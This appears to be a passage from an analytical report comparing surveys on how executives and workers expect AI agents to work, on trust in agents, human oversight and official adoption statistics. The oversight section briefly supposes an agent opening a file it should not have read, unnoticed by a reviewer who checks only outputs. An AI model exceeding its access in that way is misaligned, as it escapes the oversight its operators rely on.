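The table counts 305 answers, while the text gives a sample of 130, and KPMG does not explain the difference. The 4% may be the most surprising figure, because it means almost none of these leaders expected an AI colleague in the sense of an equal. Most expected either the human or the agent to be in charge, and more of them expected the agent to be.

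KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) covers 237 US leaders surveyed in February and March 2026. It describes expectations about agent-led work as "recalibrated", with 57% now expecting people to manage and direct agents. That is about double the 27% in the table, which came from a survey about three months earlier. But Accounting Today's *Agentic AI deployments more than doubled over 2025* reports that 76% in that earlier survey said people would primarily manage and oversee agents, which would mean the share had fallen.

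The 76% and the 44% add up to more than 100%, so they cannot both come from a single-answer question like the one in the table. These swings seem more likely to come from a different question or a different mix of respondents than from many executives changing their minds over one winter. The 44% therefore shows little more than that many executives found the idea of an agent leading a project plausible in late 2025.

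Microsoft's 2025 report describes three phases of AI use, all with people in charge. In the first, AI acts as an assistant. In the second, agents join teams as "digital colleagues" that take on specific tasks at a person's direction. In the third, agents run whole processes while people set the direction and check in as needed. By then every worker is an "agent boss" who builds, delegates to and manages agents. A supply chain worker, for example, would leave the logistics to agents and deal with exceptions and suppliers.

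When Microsoft's survey asked what people "could see" becoming part of their own or their team's job within five years, only 36% of leaders and 21% of other employees chose managing agents. Microsoft also reported that 82% of leaders were confident they would use agents as digital team members to expand their workforce's capacity within 12 to 18 months, but that figure includes everyone who had "at least medium confidence".

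Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) describes the same division of labour, in which agents carry out more of the work while people direct it and are responsible for the outcomes. In its survey of 20,000 workers in ten countries, 86% said they treated AI output as a starting point and stayed responsible for the thinking. The survey excluded people who never use AI at work, so its results do not show a trend from 2025.

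KPMG's project leads and Microsoft's agent bosses could both exist in one office. An agent could assign tasks and chase deadlines on a project while its human manager decides whether the project continues. When a survey respondent says an agent will "lead", it is unclear whether the agent could also change the budget or overrule a team member.

### Supervising other agents

Deloitte asked leaders when most of their agents would coordinate with each other across functions and complete multistep tasks autonomously. A quarter expected this within two years and 58% within four. Some organisations already let agents interact without human involvement. In the MIT-BCG survey, 52% of respondents at organisations with extensive agentic AI said they do this in internal processes, compared with 30% at organisations running pilots. Only 27% of the extensive users said they let their agents interact this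 way with other organisations' agents.

Supervising another agent differs from coordinating with it. Heath Ledger, the accounts-payable agent, coordinates with a purchasing agent when it asks for a missing order, but supervises that agent if it can reject its work and send it back. The difference matters for oversight because a firm that lets one agent supervise another has delegated some of the checking as well as the work. Capgemini's question is the only one here that mentions supervising other AI, and it combines supervision with team membership.

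Some executives expect human supervision to thin out as well. In Capgemini's second survey, according to Quinn, 38% believed that agents would become self-learning and need minimal human supervision within three to five years. (This is unrelated to the other 38%, the share of organisations with agents in human teams by 2028.)

### Deciding

Deloitte's respondents seem to expect more autonomy than those in the MIT-BCG survey, where 35% expected AI to have decision-making authority. In Deloitte's survey, 61% expected most of their agents to be "largely autonomous, with humans serving primarily in an oversight role" within four years. But because that wording gives people an oversight role, an executive could agree with it and still think that a person would make every important decision.

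People remain responsible for business decisions that AI informs or carries out. When KPMG asked in spring 2026 who was accountable for these decisions, 34% named a particular senior executive, such as the chief information officer, and 32% named the chief executive or executive committee. Another 14% named the head of a business unit, and 10% named a central AI committee. Most of these people are not closely involved in the work, so a chief information officer, for example, may be accountable for thousands of agent decisions without having seen any of them.

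KPMG also asked what leads a company to override an AI output. The most common reason was conflict with legal or regulatory requirements (47%), followed by confidence or quality scores below a set limit (43%). Only 29% cited a difference between the AI's recommendation and their own business judgement. Respondents could choose several answers, so this does not prove that the other 71% defer to the AI. But if managers seldom overrule an agent simply because they think it is wrong, the agent has considerable authority, whatever its formal role.

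### Does the share fall as authority rises?

| Role | What respondents expected | By when | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks | AI as an assistant | 3 years | 61% | Ransbotham and colleagues |
| Advising | AI as a coach | 3 years | 42% | Ransbotham and colleagues |
| Advising | AI as a mentor | 3 years | 36% | Ransbotham and colleagues |
| Working in a team | AI as a colleague | 3 years | 35% | Ransbotham and colleagues |
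| Working in a team | Agents as members of human teams | 2028 | 38% | Capgemini |
| Leading projects | Agents leading specific projects | 2–3 years | 44% | KPMG |
| Supervising agents | AI as a team member or supervisor of other AI | 12 months | 60% | Capgemini, via Quinn |
| Deciding | AI with decision-making authority | 3 years | 35% | Ransbotham and colleagues |
| Deciding | Most agents largely autonomous, with people overseeing | 4 years | 61% | Deloitte |
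| Managing people | AI as a boss | 3 years | 18% | Ransbotham and colleagues |

The table's rows mix different respondents, dates and questions, so it can't show that as many executives expect autonomous agents as expect AI assistants, even though it seems to. Deloitte's leaders were all already working on agents and were looking four years ahead. They were surveyed a year later than the MIT-BCG respondents, many of whom had no agents.

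The comparison is more reliable within the MIT-BCG survey, where the same people answered for the same date. The share is 61% for an assistant, 42% and 36% for the two advisers, 35% for a colleague, 35% for decision-making authority and 18% for a boss. Investment by extensive users follows a similar pattern, with 79% investing in AI that informs a decision and 54% in AI that makes and implements one. So fewer executives expect AI to take roles with more authority. They also expect all of these roles to become more common, and the roles with the most authority start from the lowest base.

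### Trust, by agent and by task

Trust in fully autonomous agents, however, has fallen. In Capgemini's April 2025 survey, 27% of respondents trusted them, down from 43% a year earlier. Nearly two in five executives thought the risks of implementing agents outweighed the benefits. In the second survey, 71% of organisations said they did not fully trust autonomous agents for enterprise use.

Capgemini links the fall in trust to privacy and ethical concerns. Its figures do not obviously support another possible cause, experience with agents. Among organisations that had begun implementing agents, 47% had above-average trust in them, compared with 37% of those still exploring. Working with agents may build trust, as Capgemini suggests, but it is at least as likely that organisations that already trusted agents were quicker to implement them.

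Executives may also have understood "agent" differently in the two surveys. KPMG saw reported deployment of agents drop late in 2025, and its head of AI attributed this partly to leaders adopting a stricter definition of an agent. An executive who pictured a chatbot in 2024 and software that pays suppliers in 2025 might report less trust the second time without trusting either one less than before.

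Trust also varies with the task. PwC asked 308 US executives in late April 2025 which tasks they trusted agents to handle.

| Task | Share who trusted agents with it |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 38% |
| Performance improvement | 35% |
| Daily collaboration with human team members | 31% |
| Autonomous interactions with employees | 22% |
| Financial transactions | 20% |

The order of the tasks is more informative than the percentages, which may depend on how many tasks each executive could select. About half as many executives trusted agents with financial transactions as with data analysis. The condition for checking would lead us to expect this, since a person can correct a bad analysis before acting on it but can't stop a wrong payment that has already left the account. Fewer executives trusted agents to interact with employees autonomously (22%), where the agent deals with staff without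 a manager in between, than to collaborate with people (31%).

### Oversight and its cost

Most executives think people should stay involved. Nearly three-quarters of those in Capgemini's survey said the benefits of human oversight outweighed its costs, and 90% considered human involvement in AI workflows either positive or cost-neutral.

Companies have acted on this view, according to KPMG's surveys. CIO Dive reported that in the third quarter of 2025, more than three in five leaders said they were putting people in the loop because they lacked trust in agents, up from 45% a quarter earlier. By early 2026, 63% of leaders required people to validate agents' outputs, up from 22% a year earlier.

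In KPMG's spring 2026 survey, the most popular way of limiting the risks of agents, chosen by 52%, was to have a person validate outputs without overseeing each action or decision. This saves a great deal of time, and it works if errors are visible in the output. But the reviewer could miss that an agent opened a file it should not have read, or that it matched an invoice to the wrong order and then accurately described that match.

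Executives' belief that oversight is worth its cost is an opinion, not a measurement. When they expressed it in April 2025, only 2% of their organisations had deployed agents at scale, so few had seen the full cost. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reported in August 2026 that 40% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling agents. At $3 per check, as in the earlier invoice example, the monthly cost of review rises from $3,000 for 1,000 documents to $300,000 for 100,000.

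There are signs that the burden of overseeing agents is growing. One vice-president of engineering interviewed by Deloitte expected at least 30% to 40% of working time to shift to observing agents. In KPMG's spring survey, 43% of leaders named human oversight skills as one of the biggest challenges in deploying agents, second only to data. In an IBM survey of 1,667 senior executives, conducted with the research firm Oxford Economics between April and June 2026, 75% said they had seen governance, risk or compliance delay AI-driven action, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). Some of those delays were presumably useful, since governance is partly meant to prevent hasty action.

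More advanced users of AI seem to build more control over it. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,131 senior leaders in July and August, found that 86% of organisations with an established return on AI had a formal system for managing AI across at least several functions, compared with 31% of those still experimenting.

### Expecting autonomy without trusting it

Some executives expect autonomous agents and also distrust them, so a split between enthusiasts and sceptics can't fully explain these results. In Deloitte's survey, 61% of leaders expected most of their agents to be largely autonomous within four years, and 70% said an inability to trust and govern agents was holding them back. These shares add up to 131%, so at least 31% of the leaders, or about 155 people, must have given both answers. In Capgemini's second survey, 60% expected AI team members or supervisors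 and 71% lacked full trust, so the minimum overlap is also 31% if both figures cover the whole sample.

The gap between what executives expect of agents and how much they trust them is partly due to timing. Questions about trust concern current agents, while questions about expectations look up to four years ahead. A manager who would not let today's agent release a payment may well expect a better one to do so by 2030.

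Some executives may also expect more autonomy from agents than they want. In Capgemini's survey, 93% of leaders thought that scaling agents over the following year would give them a competitive edge. One life sciences manager told Deloitte that a company that did not move towards autonomous agents might be irrelevant in five or ten years. People who feel this competitive pressure will forecast more autonomy whether or not they trust it. Those who expect changes they do not want are probably a minority, at least where tasks are concerned. Ransbotham and colleagues asked respondents whether they hoped or feared that AI would do some of their current job tasks in five years. At every stage of agentic AI adoption, at least 78% hoped so and at most 32% feared it. But someone who would gladly hand over a few tasks may still not want an agent that makes decisions alone, which the question did not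 cover.

The most convincing explanation is that "largely autonomous" and "fully autonomous" mean different things, and a firm can make its agent largely autonomous by choosing which tasks to trust it with. Chandra Kapireddy, formerly head of generative AI at the US bank Truist, could not think of any customer-facing use in financial services that affected the bank's decisions and had no human in the loop. Another leader interviewed by Ransbotham and colleagues described taking people out of the loop for some low-risk uses.

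Suppose a firm receives 1,000 invoices a month. Eight hundred are for less than $1,000 each and total $200,000, and the other 200 total $1.8 million. The firm lets its agent pay the small ones alone and requires a manager's signature on the rest. The agent then handles 80% of the invoices by itself, while a manager approves 90% of the money. The finance director could truthfully tell Deloitte that the agent is largely autonomous and tell Capgemini that she does not trust fully autonomous agents.

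Her position is coherent as long as the manager has time to read what he signs. At three minutes each, 200 invoices take him ten hours a month. If the business grows tenfold, they take 100 hours. The firm can then hire more reviewers, raise the $1,000 limit, or let him review each invoice faster. Raising the limit gives the agent more autonomy even if nobody trusts it more. Faster review also gives it more autonomy, but less visibly, and the firm could still tell KPMG that a person validates the agent's output.

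## What workers and managers will accept from agents

Executives mostly forecast what agents will do, while people who would work beside agents are more often asked how they would feel about it. Most sponsors of these workforce surveys again sell agents or related software. Several results published as the views of "employees" come largely from managers, so interpreting them depends as much on the respondents' jobs as on the questions.

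### Agents as colleagues and as bosses

Workday (2025), which sells personnel and finance software, reported that 75% of employees were comfortable working alongside AI agents, 30% with being managed by one, and 24% with agents operating in the background without human knowledge. The survey, run in May and June 2025, covered 2,950 people on at least three continents, all full-time decision-makers or leaders of software implementation. ASIS International's *You're Not My Real Boss! Workers Balk at AI Agent Managers* calls them business leaders, which is more accurate than "employees". Workers who don't make decisions about software, such as accounts clerks, might answer differently.

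The gap between colleague and boss was wider still in Singapore, where Workday's *Sharp Contrast Revealed* (2025) put the two figures at 83% and 8%. (Computer Weekly's *Workday research* gave the global 30% as the share who were uncomfortable with an AI manager, which is the wrong way round.)

The best evidence on whether people would accept an AI boss comes from a pollster that does not sell AI agents. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University telephoned a random sample of 1,397 US adults in March 2026. It asked whether they would be willing to work directly under an AI program that assigned their tasks and set their hours. Eighty percent were unwilling and 15% were willing. Among white-collar workers, who are more likely to encounter an AI agent at work, 88% were unwilling. The question did not cover pay or dismissal.

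The careers company Careerminds commissioned a September 2026 survey of 600 full-time UK employees. According to Workplace Insight's *Third of people think AI would do a better job*, 36.7% thought that replacing their line manager with an AI system would make them more productive, 25.5% thought it would make them less productive, and the rest expected no difference. But 74.2% wanted performance feedback from their line manager, and only 14.2% wanted it from AI. These answers are compatible, since someone can expect to be more productive under an AI manager and still not want one.

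In that survey, senior staff were more likely to expect an AI manager to make them more productive. Among directors and above, 64% expected this, compared with 38.5% of managers and 26.2% of entry-level staff. TechRadar's *A third of workers believe having an AI boss would make them* misreported the managers' figure, saying that almost 40% thought gains unlikely.

Resume Now, a CV-writing service, surveyed more than 900 US workers and found that 66% thought AI-led management would make the workplace fairer and more efficient. However, 62% would prefer to report to a human manager and 34% to an AI one. HRreview's *Move over, human bosses* reports these preferences, although its headline says that most staff want AI in charge.

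### How much work people would hand over

In August 2025 Asana, which sells project management software, surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the US and UK. HR Dive reported that workers would delegate 27% of their work to agents now and expected to delegate more than 40% within three years. The AI Economy's *Workers Hesitant to Trust AI Agents with Their Work* gives the three-year figure as 43%, but describes the 27% as work that people already delegate. HR Dive's version seems more plausible, because the most common uses were taking meeting notes (43%), organising documents (31%) and scheduling meetings (27%), which would rarely make up a quarter of someone's job.

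Of the same workers, 62% called the agents unreliable, 57% said they confidently gave wrong information, and 54% said they created extra work. In addition, 56% said agents did not learn, and 49% said they did not understand the team's work. Asana had something to gain from these last two complaints. On the day the results came out, Asana (2025) launched "AI Teammates", which it advertised as understanding the context of an organisation's work and improving with feedback.

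Mark Hoffman, who leads Asana's research group, told The AI Economy that people were happy to delegate administrative work but not "things that represent them". They were especially reluctant to let agents handle relationships and creative work.

Microsoft got a much warmer response (Benzing 2025, *Chapter 4*). Of 1,800 respondents in nine countries, 70% said they were excited to manage a team of agents, and more than two in three thought their team would be better off with at least one. The survey calls them "employees", but all were managers, directors or executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. People who already manage others may find it easy to imagine managing agents. Only 21% of the non-leaders in Microsoft's earlier survey could imagine doing so.

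BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 11,749 people, separates managers from other employees more clearly. About a third of respondents were white-collar "frontline" employees who manage nobody. Among regular AI users, 61% thought agents could do at least half of their job within three years. The share was 52% for frontline employees and 65% for managers and leaders, so the overall figure is high partly because managers and leaders make up two-thirds of the sample. People who think an agent could do half their job also don't necessarily agree that it should.

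### Asking about one task at a time

People who answer questions about "agents" may be picturing anything from a note-taker to a boss. Shao and colleagues reduced this problem by asking about specific tasks. Between January and May 2025, they recruited US workers through the freelance platform Upwork, the research platform Prolific, and LinkedIn. Each worker described their job in a short recorded interview, then confirmed which tasks from their occupation they knew. After considering whether they enjoyed each task and whether losing it might threaten their job, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do it completely and how much collaboration with AI it would need. The study collected ratings from 1,500 workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts to rate what agents could do at the time.

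For 46.1% of tasks, workers' average desire for automation was above the midpoint of 3. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6.2% averaged 2 or less. Payroll clerks were keen for AI to issue and record corrections to people's pay (4.60), but accountants and auditors did not want it to prepare and examine financial records (1.75). In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above 3. One art director wanted help with repetitive work but "no content creation".

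The Human Agency Scale runs from H1 (the agent works alone) to H5 (constant human involvement). Workers and experts chose the same level for only 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than experts for 47.5%, and experts chose a higher level for about a quarter. Even among the ten occupations with the largest disagreement, workers wanted more human involvement than experts in some and less in others.

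| Occupation | Workers' most common level | Experts' most common level |
|---|---|---|
| Financial examiners | H4 | H1 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | H2 | H1 |
| Medical transcriptionists | H2 | H1 |
| Lawyers | H3 | H2 |
| Public relations specialists | H3 | H4 |
| Aerospace engineers | H3 | H5 |

Bookkeepers, whose work is closest to that of the accounts-payable agent Heath Ledger, mostly chose H2, or minimal human input. The experts thought an agent could do the work without them.

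Shao and colleagues treat the workers' ratings as the level of involvement they desire, but the question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A financial examiner who chose H4 may have wanted to stay in control or doubted that the AI would get it right. Disagreement based on doubt should shrink as agents improve and workers see the results, but disagreement based on wanting control might not. The experts were judging agents from early 2025, so they would probably choose lower levels for many tasks today.

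Workers also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. After allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues found that differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in desire for automation. Some occupations, including payroll clerks, had just ten respondents. An employer could use these results to decide which tasks to ask its staff about, but they don't adequately replace asking staff directly.

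### Which limits recur

Four limits on agents come up in discussions of what workers will accept, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Limit | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| No agent as boss | Quinnipiac University: 80% unwilling. HRreview: 62% prefer a human manager. Workday: only 30% comfortable | Some expect to be more productive under one |
| No agents working unseen | Workday: only 24% comfortable | No other survey here asked this directly |
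| A right to refuse | None that is direct | No survey here reports a result on it |
| No agent in hiring or pay | Workday: trust is among the lowest for hiring and finance | Resume Now: 73% support AI having a say in hiring, layoffs and budgets |

Only the objection to AI bosses has solid support from several surveys, including one with a random sample.

The figure on visibility comes only from Workday, and its meaning depends on the wording. ASIS International describes the 24% as comfortable with AI operating "without direct human oversight", but Workday's release refers to agents operating without human knowledge. Heath Ledger can schedule a matching invoice with nobody watching, although everyone in the finance team knows that it does this. Someone could accept that and still object to an agent nobody had told them about. Other surveys suggest that workers want more openness in general.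 In Resume Now's survey, as HR Dive reported, 85% said more transparency about AI would increase their trust in their employer. Salesforce's *Three quarters of ANZ knowledge workers embrace AI agents* reports that many workers in Australia and New Zealand find trust and transparency lacking in their organisations.

A right to refuse could mean refusing to work with an agent at all, or refusing a particular action it proposes. The closest evidence on refusing to work with an agent at all is a survey by the recruitment company Howdy.com, which HR Dive mentions. About one in five of more than 1,000 US professionals said they felt pressure to use AI tools in situations they were unsure about. This suggests some people would use such a right, but the survey did not ask whether they wanted one.

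The second kind of refusal is already common among people who build software. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports on a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. Sixty percent blocked agents from making unapproved changes to systems, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. These figures describe the respondents' own practices, so they do not show how many employers require them. eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* cites another 2026 survey, with 1,053 responses, in which 65% of teams using agents let them write data only with a person in the loop and 25% gave them full autonomy to do so.

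The Workday and Resume Now results on hiring may conflict less than they seem to. An AI system "has a say" in hiring if it ranks the applicants, even if a manager then ignores the ranking. Workers could support that and still distrust an agent that picks the new employee. The results on pay are even less clear. ASIS International reports that 40% of Workday's respondents were comfortable with AI making critical financial decisions, but those decisions may not include setting salaries. The payroll clerks who wanted AI to correct pay errors were talking about recording a decision that somebody else had made.

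### Workers compared with executives

Workers and executives give surprisingly similar estimates of how much work agents will take over. The knowledge workers Asana surveyed expected to delegate 43% of their work within three years, and the executives surveyed by Ransbotham and colleagues thought AI would be able to do 46% of their job tasks over the same period. The match may be partly coincidence, because the first figure is the share of work people expect to give AI and the second is the share they think it will be able to do.

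Comparisons within one survey are safer, and in both of these surveys senior people are more enthusiastic. BCG found a gap of 13 percentage points between frontline employees and their superiors on whether agents could do half their job. In the Careerminds survey, directors and entry-level staff differed by almost 38 points on the benefits of an AI manager.

Views also differ on who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. Most leaders in KPMG's spring 2026 survey said a senior executive or the executive committee was accountable for decisions involving AI. When Asana asked knowledge workers who was responsible when agents failed, 33% said that no human was or that they did not know, 22% named the end user, 20% the IT team and 9% whoever had built the agent. The surveys were months apart and asked different questions. Still, workers who expect to be blamed for an agent's errors have good reason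 to want an approval step, and those who think nobody is responsible have less reason to report errors.

Poor communication may explain some of this. BCG found that 54% of frontline employees and 55% of managers said their company had no clear guidance on managing teams of people and AI, compared with 41% of leaders. Leaders may know of rules their staff have not heard about, or may consider a policy document clear guidance when the people who must follow it do not.

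### Why comfort may not predict behaviour

In BCG's survey, 52% of respondents had only a limited understanding of what AI agents are, so their comfort with an agent as a colleague may rise or fall once one starts tagging them in tasks.

People also use agents they distrust. In Asana's survey, 77% used agents and 62% called them unreliable. If both figures cover the whole sample, at least 39% did both. This can be sensible, since an unreliable note-taker may still save time if its user can spot the mistakes.

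Even people's stated plans can be a poor guide to what they will do. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 31% of respondents used agents at work and another 17% planned to. If all of them had followed through and nobody else had started, 48% would have been using agents the following year. In an April 2026 survey, 59% were. The two surveys used different samples, so part of the difference may be due to chance or selection, but many people who had no plans to use agents seem to have started using them.

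One likely reason is that workers often do not get to choose. Quinnipiac's respondents could turn down an AI supervisor without consequence, but an employee whose firm brings one in has to weigh it against looking for another job. The poll also did not ask how much extra pay would make an AI supervisor acceptable. Surveys may also miss objections. Shao and colleagues warn that some workers may have held back honest answers because they worried about job security or surveillance.

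Attitudes may shift with experience, although the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Workday says that trust in agents rises dramatically with use, citing a survey in which 36% of respondents at organisations exploring agents trusted their organisation to use them responsibly, compared with 95% at organisations further along. This measures trust in the employer more than in the agent. It also compares different organisations at one time, and organisations whose managers distrusted agents may never have got past exploring them.

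How comfortable people are overseeing agents does not reliably indicate how well they do it. BCG found that 52% of respondents spent more time than before reviewing and correcting AI output, but this does not show how many errors they caught.

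## How survey expectations compare with official statistics

Published figures for how many organisations now use agents differ widely, which makes forecasts about agents harder to judge. In spring 2025, 35% of organisations in the MIT-BCG survey had adopted agentic AI, but only 2% of those surveyed by Capgemini had implemented agents at full scale. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a US Census Bureau survey that covers all kinds of AI, not just agents. It reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

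All four figures can be right, even though they appear to show more organisations using AI agents than using AI at all, because the surveys had different respondents and questions.

### Pilots, small firms and weighting

The gap between 35% and 2% is mostly due to different thresholds for what counts as adoption. Another 12% of organisations in Capgemini's survey had implemented agents at partial scale, and 23% had launched pilots. Adding these to the 2% gives 37%, close to the MIT-BCG figure, which presumably includes pilots too. Capgemini thought this adoption was remarkably fast, so it asked 900 of its 1,500 respondents to confirm their answers and got similar results.

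The comparison also depends on definitions. Capgemini classes ChatGPT as an assistant rather than an agent, which excludes a lot of ordinary AI use, but it allows that an agent may run on software with no AI in it. A company with such software could correctly tell Capgemini that it had an agent and tell the Census Bureau that it did not use AI.

The biggest difference between the agent surveys and the Census survey is firm size. Capgemini surveyed only very large companies, while most US firms have fewer than five employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, gives the share of firms and of employment in each size class. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six Census readings of AI use by firm size, up to 4 October 2026. Combining the two shows what weighting does. (Willison's four smallest classes,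 all between 21% and 24%, appear here as one.)

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

The share of firms using AI is 23% when each firm counts once and 34% when the same answers are weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure still does not measure how many people use AI, because it counts all 5,000 employees of a firm where only the marketing department uses it.

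Weighting explains only part of the gap between executive surveys and official statistics. In a November 2025 survey of senior executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, firms using AI accounted for 78% of employment. The Census Bureau's figure was 18%. Allen thinks a considerable share of this gap comes from the mix of firm sizes, but weighting by employment raises the Census figure only to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points. Allen's other explanations probably matter more than the note suggests. Census respondents may report only substantial uses of AI, or not know what their colleagues do, and executives may feel pressure to say that their firm uses it.

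The Census figure is probably too low as a measure of any AI use at all. Allen also cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% of US workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. Firms where somebody uses AI must therefore employ at least 41% of workers, and a good deal more unless everyone at those firms uses it. The two surveys cover slightly different workers (the Census Bureau leaves out government, for example), but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

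More recent private figures are higher and have similar complications. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, showing that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. That is twice the Census Bureau's figure, even though Ramp's index leaves out free tools and AI built into other software, which should make it lower. The businesses in Ramp's data are therefore probably unusual.

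Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of respondents from large organisations who reported scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills, 2026) describes a survey by the services company Genpact in which 79% of 2,005 executives reported agents in production, which requires only one working agent anywhere in the company. *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that only 20% said their organisations used agents broadly and consistently across functions.

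### What the Census Bureau asks

The Census survey is far larger than any of these. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses a year, splits them into six panels and contacts one panel every two weeks. For its AI supplement, it pooled all six panels between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded, or roughly one in ten.

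Participation is voluntary, so the Bureau adjusts the weights for differences in response by state, sector and size. The top size class in this adjustment is 20 employees or more, so it cannot correct for differences in response between firms of 30 and 30,000 people. It also cannot correct for any tendency of AI users to be more likely to respond, though this is probably a smaller problem than in a survey wholly about AI, since the Bureau also asks about sales, prices and staffing.

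Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer of 15 business functions. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). 65% of firms reported that employees used generative AI for three or fewer kinds of task. Writing or editing was the most common (85%), followed by searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%).

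The survey includes little about agents. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), the questionnaire for the supplement, mentions "virtual agents" only in lists of examples of AI, alongside voice recognition. No question covers what an AI system may do alone, who checks its work or who is responsible for it. An earlier supplement asked about applications of AI, but the U.S. Census Bureau (2025) replaced that question.

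The survey question closest to the idea of an AI employee is whether AI performed a task that an employee used to do. A firm with an accounts-payable agent like Heath Ledger would answer yes, but so might a firm that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements. Among adopters, 66% said AI only supplemented employees' tasks, so at most about 6% of all firms used it to take over a task. Of the firms that did, 71% handed over only a small number of tasks.

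The Bureau has also changed its main question twice. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. It now asks about use in "any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used AI only to match invoices could truthfully have answered no before the change and yes after it. Allen calculates that reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services, perhaps because an accountancy firm's product is hard to separate from its office work.

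In October 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI", adding a note that the old name was AI. Willison wondered whether this would affect the answers, but so far it does not seem to have. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census data, puts the share of US employers that report using AI of some kind at 24.6% in the last reading with the old term, 24.2% in the next, and 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November.

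### How well firms predict their own use

Businesses that answered the AI supplement expected use to reach 22% within six months. By late July 2026 it was 21.8%.

The Census survey asks businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to in the next six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares these expectations with later use over several years. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis published it in July 2026. For each forecast, the paper compares the share of businesses expecting to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later. The Bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* puts the average error within 2 percentage points, with large differences between industries. An error of 2 points is proportionally much larger when 5% of firms use AI than when 20% do.

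Businesses at first overestimated how quickly they would adopt AI. In the third quarter of 2023, their answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. The error was only about half a percentage point because just 3% to 5% of firms used AI. Adoption then outpaced expectations for a while. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did in the second quarter of 2026. A forecast of no change would have missed by about three points, so businesses had some knowledge of their own plans.

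Highfill and Samuels call this a learning curve, but they want a longer series before confirming it. Their comparison also uses totals, so opposite errors can cancel out. If 3% of firms planned to start using AI and didn't, while another 3% started without planning to, the forecast would look perfect. Nobody can properly check the forecasts from the summer of 2025, because the Census Bureau broadened the question before the six-month forecast period ended.

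None of this tells us much about forecasts of agents' roles. A business that expects to use AI within six months may already have chosen the software, and one employee using it once can make the forecast correct. An executive who expects an AI colleague in three years has to guess what agents will be able to do, what they will cost and what her staff will tolerate. She also gets less practice at forecasting, since she has to wait three years to check each guess.

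Firms may also correctly predict that they will use AI but misjudge what it will do for them. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons businesses gave for adopting AI in 2016–2018 with later data on their industries. In industries where automating labour was a common reason, labour's contribution to output did not fall significantly. Industry data are too coarse to show whether AI had the effects firms expected, but they give no reason to be confident that it did.

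Executives' longer-term forecasts also differ from their recent experience. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees instead expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

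### When everyone in the sample uses AI

Microsoft's 2026 Work Trend Index covers only people who use generative AI at work. The technology news site GeekWire pointed out that this restriction was new that year.

Of the AI users in this sample, 65% feared falling behind if they did not use AI to adapt quickly. If 41% of all workers use generative AI, as in the US survey of individuals, users with this fear would make up 27% of all workers. The survey did not put the question to non-users, who would be the other 59%, so the share of all workers who fear falling behind could be anywhere from 27%, if no non-users share the fear, to 86%, if all of them do.

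Microsoft explains the exclusion in its notes but does not always reflect it elsewhere. One caption puts roughly one in five "workers" in the "Frontier zone", where capable people work in organisations that are ready for AI. The figure is 19% of AI users, which would be about 8% of workers on the same assumption. Microsoft also defines the zone relatively, placing people in it if they are clearly above the median on both individual and organisational readiness. Some people would probably qualify even if everyone were bad at using AI. These figures therefore cannot support the accompanying heading, "Workers are ready. Their organizations aren't."

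Microsoft also reports that the number of active agents in its office software grew 15-fold in a year. It counts an agent as active if, within 28 days, someone used it on at least one day or it completed at least one autonomous run. GeekWire noted that Microsoft did not disclose the starting number, so the growth could be from 1,000 agents to 15,000 or from a million to 15 million.

### A forecast that has come due

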